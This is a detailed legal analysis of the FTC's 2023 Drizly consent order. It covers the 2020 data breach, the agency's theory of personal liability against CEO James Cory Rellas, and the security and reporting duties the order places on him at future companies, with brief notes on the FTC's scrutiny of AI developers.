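# The FTC's Drizly Order and Personal Responsibility of Chief Executives for Security

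## How the FTC enforces data security and when it can name a person

In January 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, finalized an order against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace owned by Uber, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The order required Drizly to delete consumer data it did not need and to set up an information security program, meaning a written, staffed and regularly tested set of safeguards. For ten years, Rellas must also make sure that certain other companies he runs or owns have such a program.

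People concerned with security at AI companies cite the order because it imposes a duty on a person as well as a firm. When the FTC announced the settlement in October 2022, it said it bound Rellas personally because executives often change companies, and the order would follow him if he left Drizly. At an AI company, the asset most in need of protection is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. California's law on the most capable models, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines model weights as parameters that training adjusts and that help turn inputs into outputs.

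The FTC is already scrutinizing AI companies. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), makes clear that AI products are not exempt from the law the FTC used against Drizly. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed two of the leading developers. Later that month, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that it wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

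### Section 5: unfairness and deception

The FTC brings its data security cases mainly under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress created the agency in 1914 to police unfair competition, and in 1938 extended its reach to practices that harm consumers. Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined so that the FTC could define it case by case. By June 2024 the FTC had brought 47 cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices, according to *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024).

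A practice is unfair only if it meets all three parts of a statutory test. Deception is a separate ground with its own definition. The FTC (2025) sets out both in an overview of its powers, and its complaint in *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC* gives an example of each element.

| What the FTC must show | Example from the Drizly complaint |
|---|---|
| Unfairness: the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers | Criminals offered stolen customer records for sale, which exposed customers to fraud and identity theft |
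| Unfairness: consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury | Customers had no way to learn of Drizly's security failures |
| Unfairness: benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury | Cheap measures, such as asking staff for a second proof of identity besides a password, would probably have stopped the thief |
| Deception: a material statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Drizly's privacy policy promised "standard security practices" that, the FTC alleged, the company did not follow |

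The FTC's unfairness test used to be broader. From 1964 the agency also asked whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous, and in 1978 it relied on that factor when it tried to ban all advertising to children. Congress responded by withholding the agency's funding, which closed it for several days. In 1980 the commissioners wrote to two senators that they would drop the morality factor and focus on consumer injury, and Congress later put the injury test into the statute.

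One federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, wrote in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) that an unfair practice must also offend a well-established policy found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. This fourth condition is debatable, since the statute mentions public policy only as evidence the FTC may consider. It made little difference in that case because the court found a suitable policy in the common law of negligence.

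### From investigation to final order

An FTC investigation is normally confidential. Staff of the Bureau of Consumer Protection collect evidence through civil investigative demands, which can compel documents, testimony and written answers. The "subpoenas" in news reports about Anthropic and OpenAI are presumably these demands, since according to the FTC's overview the agency cannot use ordinary subpoenas to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A recipient can ask the full Commission to narrow or cancel a demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The FTC can take all of these steps without having found that anyone broke the law.

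The commissioners may bring charges by issuing a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred. The company or person charged, called the respondent, can either contest the complaint or settle by accepting a consent order, which is binding but usually comes without any admission.

Drizly and Rellas settled before the FTC formally charged them. Staff showed them a draft complaint, and they signed an agreement in which they neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction. In October 2022 the commissioners voted 4-0 to accept the agreement provisionally. They then took public comments until 1 December, the deadline given in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2022). The FTC received no substantive comments, and the commissioners voted 4-0 again to make the order final. The complaint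 is dated 9 January 2023 and was issued together with the final order.

A respondent who contests the charges faces a much longer process. An administrative law judge holds a trial, the losing side can appeal to the full Commission, and a respondent who loses there can go to a federal court of appeals. LabMD, a medical laboratory, contested a complaint that the FTC issued in August 2013. The appeals court ruled in June 2018, after the laboratory had stopped operating. The FTC can also skip its own tribunal and ask a federal district court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the Act.

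A settlement is quick, but it leaves the legal theory untested because respondents who sign a consent agreement give up judicial review. No judge considered whether Rellas was legally responsible for Drizly's security. The order is therefore good evidence of what the FTC will ask for and what one chief executive was willing to accept, but much weaker evidence of what the agency could win if an executive contested the case.

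### Why penalties usually wait for a second violation

Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains that the FTC normally cannot obtain a civil penalty just because a business has breached the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can when the business breaks an FTC rule or a consent order. This is largely because "unfair" is an open-ended word, and a company may have had no warning that a particular practice counted. Once an order is in place, the respondent knows what the FTC requires, and the statute sets a penalty for violating it.

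The Act has three main routes to a penalty:

- A respondent violates a final FTC order.
- Anyone violates an FTC rule that defines an unfair or deceptive practice, and knew or should have known that the practice was unlawful.
- Anyone engages in a practice that the FTC has already condemned in a litigated administrative case, with actual knowledge that it is unlawful.

The Drizly order exposes Drizly and Rellas to penalties, but because of the requirement of a litigated case, the FTC cannot send a copy to another chief executive and then seek a penalty for the same lapses. It would have to start a new case. The FTC usually cannot seek penalties for a first violation, but some narrower consumer protection statutes allow them.

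When the FTC announced the Drizly settlement, the maximum penalty for violating an order was $46,517 per violation. It is now $53,088, about 14 percent higher, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), and has not changed since January 2025. Agencies normally adjust their penalties for inflation every year, but the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) explained that White House budget guidance kept the 2025 levels in place because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026. The same guidance is probably why the FTC's maximum has not changed.

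A penalty that sounds small for a large company can grow because each day a respondent keeps disobeying an order is a separate offense, as Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* points out. At the current rate, one required safeguard missing for a year could in theory cost $19.4 million, though a federal district court decides the actual sum and can impose far less. An individual respondent can face these penalties personally. Alston & Bird's *FTC Settles with Drizly for Alleged Security Failures* (2022) warned that Rellas could face significant penalties for violations at his current company or a future one.

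### When the FTC can name an individual

Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", so the FTC has always been able to charge individuals. It is harder to determine when an executive is personally liable for a company's violation. The leading case on this is the Fourth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ross* (2014), which involved fraud in online advertising.

Kristy Ross was a vice president of Innovative Marketing, which sold "scareware". Its advertisements told people that a scan had found viruses or illegal pornography on their computers, when no scan had taken place, and offered software to fix the problem. The other defendants settled or failed to defend themselves, while Ross went to trial and lost. The district court barred her from similar marketing and held her jointly liable for $163,167,539.95 in consumer redress.

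The appeals court upheld a two-part test. The FTC had to prove that Ross took part directly in the deceptive practices or had authority to control them, and that she knew or should have known of the deception. It could prove the second part by showing that she actually knew, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or was aware that deception was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. The court noted that all five other appeals courts to decide the issue used the same test.

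The *Ross* opinion presents control and knowledge as a single standard for individual liability, but in practice courts and the FTC tend to separate them according to the remedy. Under the authority-to-control test, direct participation or authority to control is enough for an order about future conduct. To make an individual pay money to consumers, the FTC must also show knowledge. The FTC's complaint against Rellas fits this division. It alleges that he had authority to control Drizly's security practices or participated in them, and the resulting order did not require him to pay anything.

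Ross had argued that the FTC should have to show that she controlled the specific advertisements at issue and failed to act while aware of the fraud. A looser rule, she said, would punish people for being enthusiastic and good at their jobs. The judges answered that her rule would often leave the FTC with an order against a "lifeless entity" while the people responsible went free. They held that the FTC need not link a defendant to particular advertisements if she had authority over the company's practices.

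The evidence against Ross was nonetheless specific. Employees sought her approval for advertisements, she told staff to "add aggression" to some, and she threatened to fine a department that had not finished its work. A chief executive's authority is easier to prove, because control over company practices comes with the post. Read literally, the authority-to-control test would cover the head of almost any company that violates Section 5, even if that person never discussed security. The main restraint is the FTC's discretion. Axios, in *FTC targets Drizly CEO in proposed order following 2020 data breach* (2022), called it rare for the agency to pursue an individual executive over data security, and cited an FTC official's remark that actions against executives are more common in fraud and misleading advertising cases.

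The monetary award in *Ross* has since lost much of its force as a precedent. It rested on Section 13(b), which provides for injunctions but does not mention redress, and the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision does not authorize such awards. The FTC can still seek redress by another route after a contested administrative case, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Careless security will seldom meet that standard. An order governing future conduct, with penalties for violating it, is therefore a more realistic option against an executive whose company loses data.

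### LabMD and the wording of security orders

Penalties are only useful if a court can tell whether someone has broken the order. LabMD's case began when someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer against company policy. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people, and a data security company downloaded the file. The FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered the laboratory to maintain a comprehensive program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

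The Eleventh Circuit vacated the order. The judges assumed, without deciding, that negligent security could be an unfair practice, but they objected to the remedy. They imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had not adopted some measure "x". An FTC expert would testify that a reasonable program includes x, an equally qualified LabMD expert would disagree, and the order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could return for y and then z, until the court was in effect managing the business. Penalizing a company under such a vague order might also deny it due process. The judges suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs would have been easy to enforce.

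The ruling binds only the federal courts of Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Its practical reach is wider because a respondent can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a company with customers nationwide could choose the Eleventh Circuit. In 2019 the FTC rewrote its standard security order with the decision in mind. The new orders kept the general program but added specific safeguards against the failures described in each complaint. They also required more evidence from outside assessors and yearly certifications of compliance from senior officers.

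The Drizly order shows how much more specific the FTC's orders had become. Employees who access consumer data must use phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, which excludes codes sent by text message. Drizly must test its networks for vulnerabilities every four months and commission a simulated attack at least once a year. An independent professional must assess its security program every two years for 20 years, and may not rely primarily on management's word.

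A court could check most of these items without choosing between rival experts. But the order also broadly requires a program that protects consumer information, with safeguards suited to the volume and sensitivity of the data. That requirement remains open to the objection that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*. Since Drizly and Rellas waived judicial review, a court would probably consider the objection only if the FTC sued one of them for violating the order.

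## The Drizly breach and the case against its chief executive

The FTC's *Complaint* gives the fullest public account of the breach, though only from the agency's side. News reports and company announcements from the time support much of it but raise doubts about a few details.

### What Drizly stored and where

Cory Rellas and his cousin Nick founded Drizly, a Boston company, in 2012. Customers used its website and apps to order alcohol from local shops. Its databases covered more than 2.5 million people and held names, addresses, phone numbers, order histories and location data. Drizly had also bought data from other companies about consumers, such as their income level, ethnicity, marital status and home value.

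Drizly ran these databases on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. It kept its source code on GitHub, where programmers store and share code in project folders called repositories. Employees used their personal GitHub accounts to access the company's repositories.

AWS credentials work like a password, so anyone who has them can use the systems they open. If an employee saves them in a code repository, anyone who can read the code may also be able to reach customer data.

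### The 2018 incident

In 2018 a Drizly employee posted some of the company's AWS credentials in a personal GitHub repository that anyone could view. Outsiders found them and used Drizly's servers to mine cryptocurrency, which means running heavy calculations to earn digital money. They did this at Drizly's expense until the company found out and changed the credentials.

The FTC did not allege that anyone took customer data in the 2018 incident, but treated it as a warning, after which Drizly should have introduced rules and technical checks for employees who used its GitHub repositories. Drizly had other warnings. GitHub's guidance advised against storing credentials in repositories, and news reports since 2013 had described breaches that began that way. In 2018 the FTC also published a complaint against Uber, which bought Drizly in 2021. The complaint described reused passwords, missing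 multifactor authentication and AWS credentials left in GitHub code, all of which contributed to Drizly's 2020 breach.

### The July 2020 breach

In April 2018 Drizly gave one of its executives access to its repositories for a one-day hackathon, an event where people program together. He never opened the repositories again, and at the beginning of 2020 he moved to a different Drizly subsidiary, but nobody removed his access. His GitHub account had a seven-character password that he also used for other personal accounts, and he had not turned on multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity. Drizly did not require him to use a longer, unique password or multifactor authentication.

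The FTC described the intrusion as follows:

1. In early July 2020 an intruder got into the executive's GitHub account with login details from an unrelated breach.
2. The account gave the intruder access to Drizly's source code and to AWS and database credentials that employees had stored with it.
3. The intruder used the credentials to change Drizly's AWS security settings, which opened up the live customer databases.
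4. The intruder copied a table of more than 2.5 million user records.

The FTC alleged that Drizly learned of the theft only from media and social media reports that its customers' accounts were for sale on dark web forums. Drizly gave the public a different impression. It said it had discovered the hack on 13 July, according to CBS News' *Drizly Data Breach* (2020), and on 28 July it told customers that it had "recently identified some suspicious activity". News of a possible breach emerged only on 27 July, when Drizly's records appeared on a marketplace run by the hacking group ShinyHunters, according to SiliconANGLE's *For sale on the dark web* (2020). Both accounts could be true if someone at Drizly saw an earlier social media post. The FTC's account of how Drizly found out deserves more weight, because its investigators had seen the company's internal reviews of the breach.

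James Barr, a Drizly customer, argued in *Class Action Complaint* (2020) that the theft happened months earlier. He cited a dark web listing from 13 February 2020 that offered a "fresh hacked" Drizly account with a working credit card for $14. This is weak evidence that someone had already copied the whole database. Criminals often break into single accounts by trying passwords stolen elsewhere, and a listing for one account fits that explanation better. Drizly denied that the breach exposed any card details, and the FTC did not allege that it had. *Drizly Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked, lists names, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and scrambled passwords, but no card numbers.

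The FTC named three well-known and fairly cheap measures, any one of which would probably have prevented the breach.

| Measure | How it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Regularly reviewing who has access | Drizly would have found and removed the executive's unused access |
| Multifactor authentication for all employees who can open the repositories | The stolen password alone would not have let the intruder in |
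| Scanning repositories for exposed credentials | Drizly could have removed the credentials before the intruder found them |

The claim is strongest for the first two measures, which would have kept this intruder out of the repositories. With scanning alone, the intruder could still have read the source code and searched it for other weaknesses, a risk the FTC pointed out. Drizly's own reviews after the breach support the broader criticism. They found that the company had failed to run a formal security program or practice basic security hygiene.

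### The two counts

The FTC brought the first count against both Drizly and its chief executive, alleging that the company's security was unfair to consumers. Besides the three missing measures, the FTC alleged that Drizly lacked adequate written security policies and staff training, did not watch for data leaving its network, did not regularly test its defenses, and had no policy for deleting personal data it no longer needed.

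The second count alleged deception. From September 2016 until about October 2019, Drizly's privacy policy promised "commercially reasonable security practices" such as encryption and firewalls. The next version contained a similar promise. The FTC alleged that both promises were false or misleading because Drizly lacked appropriate safeguards.

It is less clear whether the FTC meant to hold Rellas responsible for these statements. The complaint attributes them to both respondents, but the FTC's *Drizly, LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2022) attributes them to the company alone. The analysis is not an official interpretation of the complaint, but its narrower reading fits the facts better. Drizly adopted the first policy almost two years before Rellas became chief executive, and the FTC did not allege that he wrote or approved either version. The case against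 him therefore depends mainly on the first count.

### What the FTC alleged against Rellas

Only a few sentences of the complaint concern Rellas himself. The FTC alleged that he was responsible because he neither put reasonable security practices in place nor properly delegated the job. On this theory, a chief executive can leave details such as how employees store their passwords to others, as long as he puts someone competent in charge of security. The FTC supported the charge with allegations about his authority, the warning he had received and the executives he had hired.

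Rellas was Drizly's chief operating officer until August 2018, when he replaced Nick as chief executive. The FTC alleged that at all relevant times he "had the authority to control, or participated in" Drizly's security practices, but it gave no example of a security decision he took part in.

Drizly granted the executive's GitHub access four months before Cory's promotion, under Nick. Cory already had some influence then. When he took over, Drizly said he had played "a more critical role in the operations of the company" in recent years, according to The Spirits Business' *Drizly names new CEO*, but that does not show that he was in charge of security. The case against him is stronger for the period after his promotion, since he ran the company for almost two years while the unused access remained in place.

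The FTC alleged that the 2018 incident put both Drizly and Rellas "on notice" of the dangers of exposing AWS credentials. It did not specify who told Rellas about the incident, when he found out or what he did next. It also did not give the month of the incident, which may have happened before he became chief executive.

Officials used stronger language in public. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said Drizly and Rellas had been "alerted" to security problems two years before the breach. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Joined by Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2022) used the same word and added that Drizly and Rellas "did not address the problem". A person can be legally on notice of a danger just by having good reason to know about it, whereas "alerted" suggests that someone told him.

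The FTC alleged that Cory Rellas, as chief executive, hired senior executives for finance, legal, marketing, retail, human resources, product and analytics, but none for security. This is the most concrete allegation against him, but part of it is open to question. In January 2018, when Nick Rellas was still chief executive, Drizly announced in *CMO, CFO and HR leadership posts filled with executives with Apple, P&G* (2018) that it had appointed heads of finance, marketing and human resources. The FTC may have been referring to later appointments to the same posts, or to hires that Cory helped make as chief operating officer.

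Drizly's future general counsel joined in February 2019, after Cory Rellas took over. In May 2020, two months before the breach, Brewbound reported in *Drizly Hires 2 New Executives, Names New Board Member* that the company had hired a new chief operating officer and a president for its cannabis delivery business. The article mentions no security appointment. Rellas was clearly filling senior posts during this period, and there is no sign that security was among them. However, the FTC did not allege that Drizly had no security staff. Khan and Bedoya went further than the complaint when they wrote that the company had failed to hire "a qualified employee responsible for data security".

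The FTC never alleged that Rellas knew about the executive's unused access and weak password or the credentials in the repository. Even its account of the 2018 incident shows at most that he should have recognized a general danger. Commissioner Christine Wilson, who opposed naming him, noted that nobody had alleged that he oversaw day-to-day security or had any expertise in it, according to Polsinelli's *Regulatory Overreach/Litigation Remedies To Curtail Regulatory Excess by Federal Trade Commission*. Two years before the FTC, Barr had also accused Drizly of failing to hire qualified security staff, but he sued only the company and its parent.

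### Whether the allegations met the legal standard

These gaps would probably not have defeated the FTC's case, because under the authority-to-control test it did not have to prove what Rellas knew. The D.C. Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, addressed this point in *POM Wonderful v. FTC*. Matthew Tupper, a former president of a pomegranate juice company, challenged an order that bound him personally over misleading health claims in its advertisements. He argued that a colleague had the final say over them and that the FTC had not proved he knew they were misleading. The judges rejected both arguments and wrote that the FTC has had to prove an individual's knowledge only when it seeks money. The FTC sought no money from either Tupper or Rellas.

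Polsinelli, a law firm critical of the Drizly case, suggested that the FTC could have difficulty proving an executive's awareness after a data breach. That is a good reason to doubt that the agency could have made Rellas compensate customers, which would have required proof of knowledge. The objection is much weaker against an order about his future conduct, and the ruling Polsinelli quotes in support concerns compensation for consumers.

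Rellas could still have tried to distinguish his case from Tupper's. Tupper had edited advertisements and managed the marketing team day to day, but the FTC described no comparable involvement by Rellas. The older cases the D.C. Circuit cited also concerned false advertising, where a company makes a statement to the public. Rellas's alleged fault was a failure to act, and a judge might have wanted more than a job title before holding him responsible for it. But a chief executive who could appoint a head of security probably had "authority to control" security in the ordinary sense of those words, so the FTC would have had the stronger argument.

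His best defense might have been that he was unlikely to break the law again. The D.C. Circuit accepted that an order may be inappropriate if a person has shown no tendency to violate the law and nothing suggests that they will. It upheld the order against Tupper partly because the FTC had found a "deliberate and consistent course of conduct". The FTC accused Rellas only of carelessness. The 2018 incident therefore also mattered because it let the agency argue that the 2020 breach was part of a pattern. Both incidents involved credentials in repositories, but the first repository was public, while the second incident involved the company's own repositories, which the intruder needed a login to open.

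Leaving Drizly would have been a weak defense for Rellas. Tupper had retired, but the judges replied that he might return or join another company that sold food or supplements. Rellas stopped being chief executive within days of the final order, and Global Drinks Intel's *Change of CEO at Drizly as COO moves up* (2023) reported its understanding that he had moved to Uber.

Drizly and Rellas settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court considered these arguments. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, they also gave up the right to have the agency state findings of fact and conclusions of law. Rellas had his own lawyer, from a different firm than Drizly's, and the agreement gave him separate signature lines for the company and for himself. It describes him as someone who, alone or with others, "formulates, directs, or controls" Drizly's policies or practices,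 and the final order repeats that description as a finding. This description of his general role, which does not mention security, is the closest he came to accepting any part of the case against him.

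## What the order requires of Rellas

The FTC's *Decision and Order* has fourteen provisions, but only Provision VII deals with security at other companies Rellas might run or own. Most of the others bind Drizly alone. The rest bind both Drizly and Rellas, mainly so that the FTC can check whether they comply.

### When Provision VII applies

Provision VII runs for ten years from 9 January 2023, the day the FTC issued the order. It applies whenever Rellas holds one of these positions at a Relevant Business:

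- majority owner
- chief executive
- another senior officer with direct or indirect responsibility for information security

The provision covers Rellas if he is "employed or functions as" one of these officers, so he could not avoid it by running a company under the title of adviser.

A Relevant Business is any business, other than Drizly and the businesses it controls, that collects, uses, discloses or stores Covered Information from 25,000 or more consumers. Covered Information means information from or about an individual consumer, such as a name, home address, email address, phone number, date of birth or even part of a card number. The order also lists account logins. Oddly, it mentions only those of Drizly's own customers, but the general definition is broad enough to cover other people's logins. That does not settle whether the definition covers a company's own secrets, such as model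 weights.

The threshold is low enough that a newsletter with 25,000 email addresses would meet it, even if none of the readers had ever bought anything. The order sets no period for counting consumers. Because storing information is enough, a company probably has to count former customers for as long as it keeps their records.

Provision VII never applied to Rellas's work at Drizly because the definition leaves out the company. Alston & Bird saw a risk that he would face penalties there. That risk came from the provisions that bind both respondents and from a ban on misleading statements, which also covers Drizly's officers.

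Rellas has 180 days to ensure that a Relevant Business has an information security program, but the order does not specify when they begin. The natural reading is that they run from the day he takes the position, or from the day a company he already leads reaches 25,000 consumers. If they ran from the date of the order, they would have ended in July 2023, and any company he joined later would have to comply on his first day.

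### Duties A to I

Provision VII lists nine things that Rellas must ensure the business does:

- **A.** Put the program in writing.
- **B.** Give the written program, with any evaluations and updates, to the board at least once a year. A company without a board gives them to the senior officer responsible for the program.
- **C.** Name one or more qualified employees to run the program.
- **D.** Assess the risks to Covered Information at least once a year, both from inside the company and from outside, and record the results.
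- **E.** Adopt safeguards against those risks. They must suit the amount and sensitivity of the data and the likelihood that something will go wrong.
- **F.** Review at least once a year whether the safeguards are sufficient.
- **G.** Test the safeguards at least once a year. This includes testing the network and applications for known weaknesses every four months and carrying out a penetration test, a simulated attack, every year.
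- **H.** Choose service providers that can protect the data, and require them by contract to do so.
- **I.** Adjust the program when the business, the available technology or other relevant circumstances change, and evaluate it at least once a year.

Rellas does not have to do this work himself. Duty C requires the business to assign it to someone qualified, which addresses the FTC's main complaint about his time at Drizly. But he has to "ensure" that the business fulfills all nine duties, and the order makes no exception for a chief executive who tries and fails.

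In a footnote to her statement on the settlement, Commissioner Christine Wilson wrote that the order does not address what happens if a board, other owners or more senior executives make it impossible for Rellas to comply. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, interpreted this to mean that the FTC may have trouble enforcing his obligations at a new company.

The gap is probably a bigger problem for Rellas than for the FTC. If a board refused to pay for a penetration test, Rellas would have failed to ensure that the business ran it. A court might well impose a small penalty, or none, on a chief executive who had pressed for the money, but that would depend on the judge's sympathy rather than the order's text. His best protection is to get the board's commitment before he accepts a post. A majority owner faces less risk because he can usually replace a board that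 obstructs him.

The nine duties also differ in how easily the FTC could prove a violation. It could easily establish whether a company has a written program and test results from the past four months. Duty E is much vaguer and open to the same objection as the order in LabMD's case. If a company Rellas ran had carried out every test and still suffered a breach, the FTC would have to argue that the company's safeguards did not suit the risks.

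The agreement that Rellas signed with the FTC allows a court to use the complaint to interpret the order, which would help the FTC in such an argument. The complaint names the missing measures that the FTC blamed for the Drizly breach, so Rellas would have difficulty claiming that he did not know what the agency expected.

### How Drizly's duties differ

Drizly's own security program, in Provision IV, has the same nine-part structure, often in the same words, but the order adds much more detail and outside supervision for Drizly.

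| Duty | Drizly | Rellas, at a Relevant Business |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the security duties | 20 years | 10 years |
| Time to set up the program | 60 days | 180 days |
| Tests for weaknesses | Every four months, and within 30 days after a reportable breach | Every four months |
| Penetration test | Every year, and within 30 days after a reportable breach | Every year |
| Specific safeguards | Twelve | None listed |
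| Deleting unneeded data and publishing a retention schedule | Yes | No |
| Third-party assessment | One covering the first 180 days of the program, then one every two years | No |
| Annual certification to the FTC | Yes | No |
| Reporting breaches to the FTC | Within 10 days of notifying another government body | No |
| Ban on misleading statements about privacy and security | Yes | No separate ban |

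The twelve safeguards cover written policies, staff training, stored credentials, passwords, multifactor authentication for staff, optional multifactor authentication for customers, limits on data access, restrictions on network connections, monitoring of data leaving the network, defenses like firewalls, source code reviews, and an inventory of consumer data. Several are direct responses to the 2020 breach. For example, Drizly must prevent employees from storing unsecured credentials on its network or in cloud services, and regularly audit who has permission to use its databases and code repositories.

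Provision VII mentions none of these safeguards. It does not expressly require Rellas's next company to adopt even the three measures that the FTC singled out in its account of the Drizly breach, though a competent risk assessment would probably lead the company to adopt all three. The FTC may have left them out because it could not know what kind of business he would run, and a fixed list might fit an online shop but not a hospital. That flexibility would also make a violation harder for the FTC to prove.

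The order requires outside assessments of Drizly's security program but not of the programs at Rellas's future companies, which is the most important difference in supervision. An FTC official must approve the assessor, who may not withhold documents from the agency by claiming that they are confidential or legally privileged. The assessor must look for gaps in the program, explain the evidence behind each finding and state how many hours each team member worked. Without assessments of Rellas's future companies, the FTC would have to rely on what he reported or ask for records itself. By contrast, its 2021 order against the phone-monitoring company SpyFone and its chief executive did require assessments.

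The order's rules on data also apply only to Drizly. The company had 60 days to delete consumer information it was not using to serve customers, apart from records it needed for legal reasons, such as showing that retailers had followed liquor laws. In the same period it had to publish a schedule stating why it collected each type of information, why it needed to keep it and when it would delete it. Drizly has to update the schedule before it collects a new type of information. The order does not limit how long a company Rellas runs later may keep its customers' data.

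The order names Rellas in only one of Drizly's duties, the annual certification. Each year the company must send the FTC a statement from Rellas, as chief executive, that it has complied with the order and has corrected or disclosed any serious lapse it knows of. If he no longer holds the post, another senior manager signs. The first certification came due in January 2024, a year after he left the job, so he probably never signed one.

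### What Rellas must tell the FTC

Rellas's reporting duties reach further into his private life than his security duties do. Within ten days of the order taking effect, he had to confirm under penalty of perjury that he had received it. A year after the FTC issued the order, he owed it a sworn report with these details:

- all his phone numbers, email addresses and homes
- every business he worked for or owned any part of
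- his title, responsibilities and degree of control at each one
- whether each was a Relevant Business
- how he was complying with each provision of the order

The order requires this full report only once, but Rellas must also send a sworn notice within 14 days if he changes his name, moves to a new home, or takes on a new title or role in any business activity. For a new title or role, the notice must state whether the company is a Relevant Business. He must also report a bankruptcy filing within 14 days.

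Rellas's security duties under Provision VII last ten years, which is how long news reports and law firms usually say the order follows him. His duty to tell the FTC about new jobs and addresses has no ten-year limit. On the order's wording, it lasts until the whole order ends after 20 years, in January 2043. If the FTC sues him in federal court for violating the order, the 20 years generally restart from the date of that complaint, but Provision VII would still end after ten.

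Other duties apply only if Rellas is the majority owner of a company or controls it. For ten years, he must give a copy of the order to that company's directors and officers, and to the employees primarily responsible for data security, and get signed receipts. The company must also create accounting, personnel and compliance records for 20 years and normally keep each record for five years.

The order does not define "control," and a chief executive hired by a board does not clearly control the company. Rellas could therefore take a post that triggers Provision VII without having to show the board the order. He would be unwise not to disclose it, since he would need the board to fund his compliance.

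Rellas also had to cooperate with Drizly's assessor and not mislead that person about anything important. The FTC can ask him for further sworn reports and for records, and he has ten days to respond. It can interview people connected with him if they agree, and its staff can pose as customers. These powers partly make up for the lack of outside assessments, but only if FTC staff decide to use them.

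### Where press accounts went wrong

The order imposes the duties to delete and limit data only on the "Corporate Respondent", Drizly. Several early accounts put some or all of Drizly's duties on Rellas too. According to CyberScoop's *FTC holds alcohol delivery app Drizly and its CEO liable*, both he and the company had to require multifactor authentication, destroy unnecessary data and limit future collection. PYMNTS also reported that both had to delete data and collect less of it. Farella Braun + Martel first described Rellas's duties correctly, but later in the same article wrote that the order required data minimization of "both".

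The mistake probably came from the FTC's October 2022 press release, which introduced a list of duties with the words "Drizly and Rellas are required to", although every item described what Drizly had to do. Rellas's separate obligations appeared only further down. The FTC's January 2023 announcement was clearer, describing his duties as "in addition to the requirements imposed on Drizly". Axios had distinguished the two sets of duties from the start.

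Other accounts misjudged how many jobs the order covers. The privacy professionals' association IAPP wrote in *FTC issues order against Drizly, CEO over 2020 breach* (2022) that the action would bind Rellas in "any new position or venture". For security, that is far too broad, because many jobs and investments would not trigger Provision VII. CyberScoop's description was slightly too narrow because it mentioned only majority owners and chief executives. The FTC's announcements put the threshold at "more than 25,000" consumers, but the order sets it at 25,000 or more.

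The FTC's official analysis of the settlement is not fully reliable either. Its summary of Provision VII omits the 25,000-consumer threshold. It also says that the order concerns the sale of "dealer management system software", a phrase presumably left over from another case, since that was not Drizly's business. None of these descriptions can change what the order requires of Rellas, because his agreement with the FTC rules out using any outside interpretation to vary or contradict the order.

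### Three examples

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 Rellas became chief executive of a small online shop that held the names and addresses of 30,000 customers. The shop would be a Relevant Business, and Provision VII would apply to him as chief executive even if he owned no shares. He would have to notify the FTC by 15 February. The shop would need a complete program by 31 July, counting from his first day.

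After that, the shop would need three rounds of vulnerability tests and one penetration test every year until January 2033. It would not need an outside assessor, and Rellas would not have to certify its compliance each year. If someone stole its customer records, the order would not require the shop to tell the FTC, though other laws might require it to notify customers or state officials. If the shop had 20,000 customers when Rellas arrived, Provision VII would start to apply when the shop reached 25,000, so he would have to track the number.

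If Rellas bought 20 percent of a company with five million users and took no part in running it, Provision VII would not apply, however poor the company's security was. Even a stake of exactly 50 percent would not make him a majority owner.

He would probably not have to report the purchase within 14 days either, since the order's reporting rule mentions ownership only where he also has direct or indirect control. He would have to report joining the board, but an ordinary director is not a senior officer. The answer would change if he began making the chief executive's decisions, because he would then "function as" one. The same would apply to a founder who sold most of his shares but kept running the company from behind the scenes.

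**Division head at a large company.** The order is hardest to apply if Rellas runs one division of a company with millions of customers. The company is plainly a Relevant Business, so his duties under the order depend on whether he is a "senior officer" with "direct or indirect responsibility for information security", phrases the order does not define.

Provision VII would probably not apply to Rellas as a division head if he handled sales and partnerships while a separate department managed all customer data. If the division had its own app and its head of security reported to him, the FTC could reasonably say that he had at least indirect responsibility for security. Because the duty concerns the "business" and not just the part he manages, he might then have to ensure that the whole company had a compliant security program, which a division head seldom has the power to do. The result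 would be clearer if the division were a separate subsidiary with Rellas as its chief executive, because he could comply by ensuring that the subsidiary had such a program.

In each of these cases, the order imposes no duty on the company. If the shop in the first example skipped its penetration test, the FTC could seek a penalty from Rellas under the order, but it would have to bring a new case against the shop.

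### What happened after the order

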